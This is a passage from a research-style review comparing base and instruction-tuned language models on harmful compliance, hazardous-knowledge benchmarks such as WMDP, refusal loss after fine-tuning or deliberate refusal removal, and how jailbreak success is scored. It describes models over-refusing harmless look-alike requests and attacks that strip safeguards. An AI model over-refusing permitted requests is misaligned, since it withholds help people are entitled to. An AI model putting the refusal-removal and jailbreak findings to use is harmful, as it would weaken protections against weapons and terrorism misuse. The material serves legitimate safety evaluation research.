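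"Base" is therefore best read as the name of a training stage, and a model at that stage may or may not have learned to refuse requests. To judge whether it has, a reader needs to know when the web text was collected, how much of the data is synthetic or instructional, what the developer filtered out and whether it added refusals. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this information for Olmo 3, but much of it is unknown for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Pythia and LLaMA 1 come closest to models trained without assistant text, but both are too old and weak to represent current models. A better comparison would use two modern models trained on the same data, with and without the assistant text, as the safety-pretraining teams have done on a small scale.

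## Instruction tuning without safety examples

Instruction tuning makes a model answer requests, which can include harmful ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that if developers ignore safety during this training, harmful content becomes easier to get from a model as it gets better at following instructions. On this view, instruction tuning increases whatever danger the base model posed. The evidence mostly supports this for models whose tuning data contain few refusals, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

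### The argument and the evidence it needs

According to this argument, a base model often rambles when someone asks it for harmful help, which makes it less useful. Instruction tuning stops the rambling. If the tuning data contain no safety examples, nothing else prevents the model from helping, so it complies with more harmful requests.

The ratio of harmful to harmless requests answered, introduced earlier as h/b, makes the argument more exact. If w stands for that ratio, the share of harmful requests a model answers is

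h = b · w

where b is the share of comparable harmless requests it answers. Instruction tuning raises b, so h rises too unless w falls by a larger factor. The base model in the earlier example answered 33% of harmless requests and 30% of harmful ones, so w was about 0.91. If tuning raises b to 95% and leaves w unchanged, the model will answer 86% of harmful requests, nearly three times as many as before. The increase disappears only if w falls to about 0.32.

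The clumsiness of base models mainly limits the harm that casual users can do. Wang, Chen and colleagues showed that people can get base models to answer harmful requests without training them further. If a skilled user's prompt already gets the base model to answer 80% of harmful requests, tuning adds less than a fifth to the number of harmful answers that user gets.

The premise that instruction tuning removes a base model's clumsiness has better support. In Hossain and colleagues' hand-sorted sample, the smallest Llama 3 model gave an answer in none of ten cases before tuning and in eight of ten after, though some of those answers may have been safe.

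To show that nothing replaces the base model's clumsiness, researchers would have to compare a base model with its own helpful-only version under the fair protocol described earlier. Messenger comes close, testing an unofficial tune of Llama 3.1 8B trained on data from which refusals had been filtered out. The tuned model complied with 82% of requests, compared with 75% for the base model. With only 20 requests, that gap is about a request and a half. The scoring also counted rambling as compliance, so it could have hidden the predicted change from clumsy to competent answers.

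The Mistral 7B pair fits the argument better. The tuned model scored about twice as high as its base version on a measure that accounts for the quality of harmful answers. However, Mistral's tuning data may have included some safety examples.

### LLaMA with and without safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of adding safety examples to instruction tuning. They tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's 2023 base model, on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of machine-written requests and answers. They also trained versions with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The examples began as questions people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed. Results were similar with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

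The researchers used two automatic measures of harm. One was a classifier trained on people's ratings of harmful conversations, on a scale from 0 to 4. It initially rated answers to everyday requests as harmful too, because it had seen only conversations in which someone was trying to provoke harm. Retraining it with 2,000 helpful exchanges corrected this, and it still rated the safety-tuned models as less harmful. The other measure was OpenAI's moderation service, which the researchers acknowledge may favour models trained on an OpenAI model's replies. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each.

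When a model was instruction-tuned without safety examples, 44 of its first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training data. General ability hardly changed. The score on BoolQ, a reading test, was 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples and 77.2% with none.

The model tuned without safety examples also gave safer replies when asked whether it agreed with a prejudiced claim than when told to write in support of it. It could evidently produce the safe answer, but usually didn't when instructed to argue for the claim.

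This experiment compares tuned models with one another, so it measures the effect of safety examples, not of instruction tuning. As a rough baseline, Kissane and colleagues found that the untuned LLaMA 7B refused about half of their harmful requests. If 88% of replies were unsafe after tuning on Alpaca's general instructions, that tuning probably removed many of those refusals. However, the two teams used different requests, and some of the base model's refusals were only statements that it couldn't help. Tuning might have removed these just by making the model more capable of answering.

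### Exaggerated refusals

Adding too many safety examples can make a model overcautious. With 2,000 of them in its tuning data, LLaMA responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo.

The wording of the safety examples matters as well as their number. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tuned several base models on 1,024 general instructions plus safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. They rewrote the safe replies as a stock refusal alone, an explanation of the danger alone, or both. With stock refusals alone, raising the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 made Llama 3.1 8B answer fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 48% to 16%. With explanations alone, the share stayed at about 70%. None of these versions complied with more than 6% of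 openly harmful requests.

Another of their experiments suggests that this happened because the model had partly learned to refuse requests that contained a certain word, rather than requests with a harmful purpose. They added the stock refusal only to training examples whose request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When they used a different word, that share did not fall.

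### Releases with little safety tuning

Some developers still release instruction-tuned models that comply with most harmful requests. Kim and Kim tested four released models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and OKTest. A language model judged the replies, and it had correctly judged 98% of 120 check examples for the harmful sets. The last row shows a Mistral base model that they tuned themselves with 256 safety examples that contained both a stock refusal and an explanation.

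| Model | Harmful requests complied with | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% / 78% | 96% / 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% / 25% | 93% / 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% / 4% | 85% / 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% / 4% | 76% / 72% |
| Mistral 7B base, tuned by Kim and Kim | 1% / 0% | 49% / 55% |

Other tests of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gave similar results. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports harmful-answer rates between 68% and 81% in six settings, and Messenger's figure was 95%.

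The four released models come from different families, so their rates alone can't show that a lack of safety examples explains Mistral's rate. The last row is better evidence because it starts from the base model of the same version. With 256 examples, that base model learned to refuse almost every harmful request, so its pretraining did not make a high compliance rate inevitable. However, it also failed to answer about half of the harmless look-alikes.

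### Losing refusals through harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its earlier training to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this for Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested the models on 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made both models more harmful, though less so than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data. The researchers suggest that a model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

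The problem also affects closed models, because some companies let customers fine-tune them. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2024), warns in a policy brief that this access brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the training method. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a small harmless dataset. Training all the weights raised the share of unsafe answers from 6% to 75%. The score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, also fell from 69% to 55%, so the training had damaged other abilities as well as refusals. With LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights, only 2% of answers were unsafe and the MMLU score was 68%. But when they used LoRA with a larger dataset, 45% of answers were unsafe.

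Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that the loss of safety often comes from poor training settings and is avoidable. With better settings, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. The 75% in Guo and colleagues' experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a careful developer should expect.

Lost refusals are also easy to restore. After the model was trained on the small harmless dataset, training it on ten safety examples reduced the unsafe rate to zero. Guo and colleagues also found that the network's internal activity still contained a signal for refusing, but a signal for complying outweighed it.

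The content of the harmless data also affects safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned three assistants with LoRA on four harmless datasets and then sent each one 5,000 harmful questions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Singapore culture | 4% | 22% | 4% |
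| Science and mathematics | 4% | 47% | 6% |
| Python code | 4% | 30% | 3% |
| Medicine | 15% | 41% | 11% |

Only the medical data clearly weakened all three models. Mistral, which had the weakest refusals to begin with, got worse with every dataset.

Li and colleagues trace the differences to three features of the data. Clearly structured answers tended to preserve refusals. When the researchers rewrote the science answers as itemised lists, Mistral's rate after training was 12%, lower than before any fine-tuning. Answers that identified the speaker as an AI also helped, and the Singapore dataset had thousands. Role-play instructions usually weakened refusals but strengthened them in some runs with Mistral and Qwen2.

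Developers can't easily predict these effects. They use automatic reward models to pick good training answers, but most of the reward models tested gave lower scores to the rewritten answers that would have kept the model safer. The dependable check is to test the model for refusals again after fine-tuning.

### Refusals from other sources

Instruction data can contain refusals even if nobody added safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals. Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on such conversations, declined requests that a LLaMA model tuned on the Alpaca data would probably have answered.

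The *Tulu 3* experiment described earlier may be another case. When trained without the safety data, the Llama model was clearly less safe but kept most of its safety score. Refusals in the general instruction data could account for part of the remaining score, and the base model for the rest.

Recent base models may already refuse often, as the Qwen3.5 base model did. If these refusals survived instruction tuning, the model would become more capable of answering but would still decline. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether they survive. The benefit of safety data in mid-training outlasted ordinary instruction tuning, but the benefit of safety labels in pretraining did not outlast it against one type of attack.

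### How far "amplifier" is the right word

Instruction tuning makes a model's output depend more on the request. InstructGPT, for example, followed instructions to be offensive or respectful more closely than GPT-3 did. None of these experiments shows that tuning makes a model more hostile in general or gives it dangerous knowledge.

The increase in harmful compliance also varies by model and user. It is probably largest for an older base model tuned on data with almost no refusals and used by someone who wouldn't write a careful prompt for the base version. It is smaller for a user skilled at prompting base models, and there may be no increase if the base model already refuses most harmful requests and keeps doing so after tuning. Developers can also prevent most of the increase with a few hundred safety examples, as the LLaMA and Mistral experiments showed.

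## How much hazardous knowledge each kind of model holds

Researchers mostly measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless enough for models to answer, so that scores don't depend on willingness to help with harmful requests. Published results compare only two base models with their own tuned versions, and in both cases the scores were about the same. Removing refusals from a tuned model also barely changes its score, but larger models score much higher than smaller ones from the same family.

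### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used test of this kind. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The current version has 3,668 four-choice questions, down from 4,157 in an early version. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on the chemistry questions despite their very different refusal rates.

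Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first worked out how a language model might help at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Publishing real weapons knowledge would have helped attackers, so the questions instead cover earlier steps, neighbouring topics and individual components. The team also removed sensitive material and anything under US export controls.

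A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a low-scoring model, which lacks this neighbouring knowledge, probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the pieces into a working plan.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions didn't test hazardous knowledge, even indirectly. A model that answered those 20 correctly and guessed the rest would score about 37%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing alone.

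### Scoring by likelihood

Evaluators usually don't ask the model to write an answer to a WMDP question. They give it the question and the four options, end the prompt with "Answer:", and look at the probabilities it assigns to the next token. If x is the prompt, the model's answer is

ŷ = argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of log p(ℓ | x)

which is whichever of the four letters has the highest probability. Suppose a tuned model gives 90% to a word that would begin a refusal, 4% to B, 2% to A and 1% each to C and D. A user would see a refusal, but the evaluator records the answer B.

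The method also suits base models. A letter is a natural continuation of "Answer:", so the model doesn't have to follow an instruction, and any extra questions it generates afterward don't affect the score. Evaluators can therefore test a base model and its tuned version in the same way, which is much harder when measuring compliance.

Scoring by likelihoods has the disadvantage that the model must answer without reasoning first. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a chemistry score of 62% for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from November 2026. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, scored 73% in a separate test that also used likelihoods. Beam may know less chemistry, or it may depend more on reasoning, which this method doesn't allow.

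Tuning could also raise a score simply by making the model more familiar with multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Deep Ignorance* by training two of their own base models on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Scores on a harder subset of the biology questions rose by only about two percentage points. But both models' pretraining had already included plenty of instruction data in its late stages, so the gain could be larger for a base model trained without it.

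### Getting answers right without the question

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, probably because the question writers qualified the correct answers more carefully than the wrong ones.

Language models can use such clues too. When the researchers gave three models only the four options, without the question, the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. At least one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had probably not memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

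All three models got the same 405 questions right when they saw only the answer choices. The researchers removed these, leaving a filtered version of 868 questions. Some of the 405 may still have tested knowledge, since an expert can sometimes spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question. So the filtered version is probably harder as well as less open to guessing.

They also made a fill-in version, which hides the options from the model. The evaluator puts each answer after the question in turn and calculates its average log probability

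(1/nₖ) Σₜ log p(aₖₜ | x, aₖ₁ … aₖ,ₜ₋₁)

where x is now the question alone, aₖₜ is the t-th token of answer k and nₖ is the answer's length. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length prevents short answers from winning just because they contain fewer tokens. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, which left 1,076.

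Scores are lower on the filtered and fill-in versions of the biology set. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full set, 65% on the filtered version and 46% on the fill-in version. The fill-in score may understate a model's knowledge, because the model might hold a fact but be likely to word it differently.

### Base checkpoints and their tuned versions

O'Brien and colleagues intended these tests for models that had never learned the hazardous material, but they also ran them on several existing open-weight models, including two base models and their tuned versions.

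| Model | All biology questions | Filtered version | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 66.4% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 63.9% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | No score | No score | No score |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned by Meta | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned as Tülu 3 | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

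On the full set, the tuned OLMo model scored one percentage point lower than its base version, and the tuned Gemma model scored three points higher than its own. If we treat the results as independent, a difference of up to about four points could be due to chance. The true margin is probably narrower because both versions of each model answered the same questions, so Gemma's improvement may be real.

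Even so, most of that improvement seems to come from better test-taking rather than new biological knowledge. The tuned Gemma model got 36 more questions right than the base model, and 25 of those were among the 405 that other models could answer from the options alone.

This evidence is limited because it comes from two pairs of small models and covers only biology. There seem to be no published WMDP scores for the base versions of Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5, and no scores for a matched pair of base and tuned models on the chemistry and cybersecurity parts. The two tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B score within about four points of each other on every version of the test, but without the base model's score we can't tell whether tuning raised or lowered their scores.

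### Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with and without refusals

More data exist for tuned models before and after their refusals were removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, on models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers altered each model in several ways, which made most of the models refuse far less. They measured knowledge with WMDP and likelihood scoring. To measure compliance, they gave the models openly dangerous requests written by another language model, 283 of them on biology, and an automatic grader judged the replies.

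The table gives the biology results. For each model, the "altered" columns show whichever altered version complied most often.

| Model | Accuracy, as released | Accuracy, altered | Compliance, as released | Compliance, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 56% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 66% | 3% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 74% | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 82% | 18% | 99% |
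| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 54% | 74% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 65% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 74% | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 81% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 84% | 21% | 98% |

Accuracy rises steadily with size in both the Llama and Qwen families and hardly changes when the models no longer refuse. As released, most of the Llama models complied with under 5% of the requests, but all the Qwen models complied with at least 20%. Several altered models complied with more than 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, that compliance rose from under 5% to as much as 95%, is therefore only approximate.

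Chemistry and cybersecurity scores were lower at every size. The largest Llama model scored 73% on chemistry and 62% on cybersecurity, and the smallest scored 40% and 36%. Accuracy in these subjects wasn't always as stable when models were altered. One altered version of Qwen 2.5 72B scored 54% on cybersecurity, down from 63% before the change, so some alterations reduced knowledge as well as refusals.

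These models all started as instruction-tuned releases, not base models, and the altered versions are closest to helpful-only models. According to FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the software is designed for chat models and may need adapting for base models. The measurements therefore compare helpful-only with safety-tuned models, while the OLMo and Gemma pairs compare base with tuned ones. There seem to be no published WMDP scores for all three kinds within a single model family. We would expect similar scores if refusals only block access to knowledge, but similar scores don't prove that this is all refusals do.

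### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Neither accuracy nor compliance alone shows how much dangerous help a model would give. The direct test would be to send realistic dangerous requests and compare the replies with experts' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such public test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use the product

E = a × c

where a is accuracy on WMDP and c is the compliance rate. With 85% accuracy and 5% compliance, E is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If compliance rises to 95% and accuracy stays the same, E is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. In the measurements above, the 405-billion-parameter model goes from 0.03 to 0.68, because its compliance reached only 80%.

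The measure is flawed because it can score a model that knows little above one that knows much more. A model that guesses at random has an accuracy of 25%, so if it complies with every request it scores 0.25, which is higher than the 0.18 (0.84 × 0.21) that Qwen 2.5 72B scores as released. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 0.38 as released, more than twice as much as the 72-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model's accuracy of 51% is not far above what always picking the longest answer would achieve.

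Subtracting the effect of guessing solves part of the problem:

E′ = ((a − 0.25) / 0.75) × c

A random guesser now scores zero, and a model with 85% accuracy and 95% compliance scores 0.76. But a fully compliant model that always picked the longest answer would still score 0.28, so the correction works better with the filtered questions.

The product also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless stand-ins. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the danger if models are less accurate on dangerous requests. Choosing among four answers is also easier than writing a correct one, which is another reason not to read 0.81 as the chance that a dangerous request gets a correct answer.

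### Harder tests

WMDP no longer separates the strongest models well. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every model tested beat the human expert score of 43.3% on the chemistry part, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 79.4%. More than a year later, Reflection AI compared newer open-weight models and the best scored 78.2%, although models had improved greatly in the meantime.

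Several newer biology tests make guessing harder by giving between four and ten statements and asking for all the correct ones. An answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time with four statements (one in 15) and 0.1% with ten (one in 1,023). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used this format, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

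The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work, is one of these tests. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Reflection AI ran the text-only questions from a later version, along with three other tests, on 13 open-weight models:

| Test | Questions | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
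|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107, all correct statements | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100, all correct statements | Under 31% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200, all correct statements | Under 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96, written answers | Under 14% | 47.9% |

The models still have room to improve on all four, whereas they may be close to the ceiling on WMDP. Their lead over experts is also more meaningful when the experts could look things up. However, the experts mostly answered questions in their own fields, so the human and model scores don't come from exactly the same set of questions.

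ABC-Bench tests whether a model can combine facts, which a high WMDP score can't show. It gives models multi-step biological design tasks and software tools. On one task, which has only ten test cases, three of the 13 models succeeded in every completed attempt, but nobody checked the designs in a laboratory.

However, these tests are less suitable for comparing base and tuned models. None of the 13 models tested is a base model, and a base model would probably have more trouble writing its answers in the required format. Even some tuned models got the format wrong by copying a dollar sign from the instructions. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring so that correct answers would still count. Refusals can also lower the scores. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and its accuracy was 37.9% with those refusals included and 39.8% without them.

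### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Because knowledge and refusals vary separately, Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report tests of each model both with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the weights or removing the refusals. The results with safeguards show how well those protections work for ordinary access through a company's service. Bowen and colleagues combine the two as follows:

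| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe behind a restricted service if the weights are secure | Not ready for any kind of release |

Beam, like o1, combines knowledge with frequent refusals. It scored highest of the 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and refused 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate.

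One objection is that a company needs to show only that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses to use them, not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other result still helps with planning. For example, weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about its successor. Critics also point out that tests can miss abilities, so a low score does not prove that a model is safe. Bowen and colleagues agree and recommend leaving a safety margin.

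A more practical objection is that someone could steal a helpful-only model built for the test. This risk is real for closed models, and Bowen and colleagues propose strict security to address it. The risk matters less for open-weight models, since outsiders can remove the refusals themselves.

The table also depends on what counts as a dangerous ability. Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with two possible limits on WMDP chemistry accuracy. Under a 60% limit, o1 and GPT-4o would count as too capable, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) would pass. Under an 80% limit, all four would pass, as would every model in Reflection AI's 2026 comparison, including Beam, which the 60% limit would exclude. Both limits are arbitrary, and the benchmark's shortcuts make it harder to justify any particular limit.

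Some developers still test open-weight models only with their safeguards in place. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter coding model with three other open-weight models. Meta did not retrain any of them to remove refusals, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to test models retrained in this way in future. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 exercises in one hacking set, more than any other model tested. It sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting an exercise. Meta thinks this may have been a mild form of refusal, and that it may partly explain why the model solved none of the hard exercises.

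## Whether the harmful answers would be of use to anyone

An answer to a harmful request is actionable if it is correct, complete, specific and usable enough to help someone carry out the task. A model can comply with a request, or know the subject well, without giving an actionable one.

Evaluators have often classed answers as harmful when they would have helped nobody. Even good answers may not be enough for a novice to succeed. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who could use the best assistants of mid-2025 completed the main set of tasks about as rarely as novices who could only search the internet.

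How alarming an answer sounds also doesn't show whether it would be useful. An answer may be full of boasts about breaking the model's rules but contain no information, while a dry list of steps under a safety warning could be accurate. A toxicity classifier would probably flag the boasts but not the list.

### StrongREJECT and earlier claims of success

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a safety-tuned model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Papers that introduce jailbreaks often report success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked such claims and found many exaggerated. One paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that looked like weapons instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the outputs were mostly empty or incoherent, and the full answers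 contained nothing a person could act on.

Their own test, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests in six categories. A language model judges whether each reply refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and marks it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With those marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as s and c, the score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores zero, however polite and clear it is, which avoids the main fault in Wang and colleagues' five-aspect average.

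To test the judge, five people rated 1,361 answers, and the researchers used the median rating as the correct score. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average. The GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments overstated it by 0.21, and StrongREJECT by only 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order, so the attacks it rated most successful were often among the less useful ones. HarmBench, a classifier that another team released at about the same time, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

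With this stricter score, only two of 37 attacks averaged above 0.5 against GPT-4o. But choosing the best attack for each request gave an average of 0.95, so the low averages for individual attacks don't show that the model is safe. Taking the best of 37 scores inflates that average somewhat, and a real attacker would also have to recognise the best answer.

Souly and colleagues suspected that many attacks make a model less capable as well as more willing. They tested this on Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, so any drop in its scores had to come from lost ability. The attacks that did most to make other models answer also tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the attacks applied.

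StrongREJECT can still overrate actionability, because a judge that doesn't know the subject may give full marks to an answer that is detailed and convincing but wrong. The scoring instructions printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also tell the judge to choose the higher mark when in doubt. O'Brien and colleagues changed the rubric to score how correct the answer is. The lowest mark means that someone who followed the answer would almost certainly fail, and the highest means that they would almost certainly succeed. This is a closer measure of actionability, but the judge still needs to know the right answer to apply it.

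Souly and colleagues also chose easy requests, which a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A perfect score therefore shows that a model will answer such requests competently, but not that its answers add much to a web search.

### Answers that only look harmful

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, re-examined answers that other tests had counted as harmful. Some argued against the request, changed the subject or made no sense. Others gave factually wrong instructions. The paper calls all of these hallucinations, although the term usually covers only the factual errors.

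The BABYBLUE benchmark puts each answer through up to six checks. A general classifier first labels the answer as harmful or not. Other checks then test whether it is coherent and whether it uses the details in the request. Depending on the subject, further checks test whether code runs in an isolated environment, whether facts match notes written by experts, and whether supposedly abusive text really is abusive.

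Human experts then reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 of them harmful. The table compares their verdicts with three automatic methods.

| Method | Answers it called harmful | Of these, harmless according to experts | Harmful answers it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (phrase matching) | 95 | 55 | 50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 40 | 20 |
| BABYBLUE | 79 | 11 | 22 |

More than a third of the answers that HarmBench flagged as harmful were harmless, as were more than half of those flagged by phrase matching. BABYBLUE wrongly flagged far fewer answers and missed about as many harmful ones as HarmBench. The review doesn't separate factual errors from irrelevance or incoherence, so it can't show how many answers contained invented facts. BABYBLUE also checks facts with a small language model, which relies on what it learned in training when there are no expert notes.

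The false alarms came mostly from attacks. When the researchers sent harmful requests directly to Mistral 7B Instruct, HarmBench and BABYBLUE both gave a success rate of 15%. Under one attack, HarmBench gave 50% and BABYBLUE gave 20%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that attacks can make a model's answers worse.

### The jailbreak tax

The damage is hard to measure on real harmful requests, because few people can check the answers and publishing the correct ones would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this with harmless questions. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, used eight kinds of attack to get answers anyway, and compared those answers with the known solutions. If U₀ is a model's accuracy before the refusals were added and U₁ its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, the jailbreak tax is

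tax = (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

The paper uses U₀ for its "base" model, which is an ordinary instruction-tuned model without the extra refusals, rather than one that has only been pretrained.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the tax on school-level mathematics ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%. The model normally solved 94% of these problems, so a tax of 91% left it solving about 8%. An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax. The tax was no lower for larger models, and it wasn't consistently higher for harder problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was tested with its own safety training rather than an artificial refusal, lost up to 26% of its accuracy under attacks that got an answer more than 99% of the time.

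The biology results have to be read differently because the questions came from WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 79% on them before refusals were added, so losing all its knowledge would produce a tax of only about 68%.

Some attacks had almost no jailbreak tax, including retraining the model to answer again, which anyone with the weights can do. The loss therefore comes from the attack and isn't inevitable with safety tuning. This agrees with the measurements on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, where most altered models kept their WMDP accuracy after losing their refusals. Developers can't rely on the jailbreak tax to protect an open-weight model.

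### Shallow answers compared with damaged ones

Base models fall short because they haven't learned to give full, organised answers, even though their abilities are undamaged. In the tests described earlier, the Llama 2 70B base model's direct answers lacked depth and detail, and the Mistral 7B base model scored about half as high on StrongREJECT as its tuned version.

No study seems to have compared a base model with a tuned model whose refusals have failed, on the same task and with checkable answers. The Mistral pair comes close, but the tuned version hardly refused, so nobody had to get past its safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues tested no pretrained models.

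Such a study could extend their method. Researchers would start from one base model, tune a copy to be helpful, and train a second copy to refuse a harmless subject that requires long, practical answers, such as repairing a machine. They would prompt the base model with worked examples on other subjects and try several kinds of attack on the refusing copy. The helpful copy's answers would show how good the others could have been. Every model would get the same number of attempts, and experts would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

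The study should also count the requests that go unanswered, which the jailbreak tax ignores. A suitable measure is

usable answers = P(answer) × P(usable | answer)

Suppose the base model attempts 60% of the tasks and half its answers are usable, while the refusing copy answers 90% under attack and a third are usable. Both then give usable answers to 30% of the tasks, even though the base model attempts fewer and its answers are more often usable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% usable answers, researchers would need about 390 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if all models receive the same tasks.

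### Terrorism requests

In a 2026 article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Adam Hadley reports a pilot test of how 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, responded to requests for help with terrorism. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which built the test. The models fully refused in 57% of nearly 2,500 replies. In another 15%, they gave a warning or an initial refusal and then supplied the content. Graders judged that about a third of all replies gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return.

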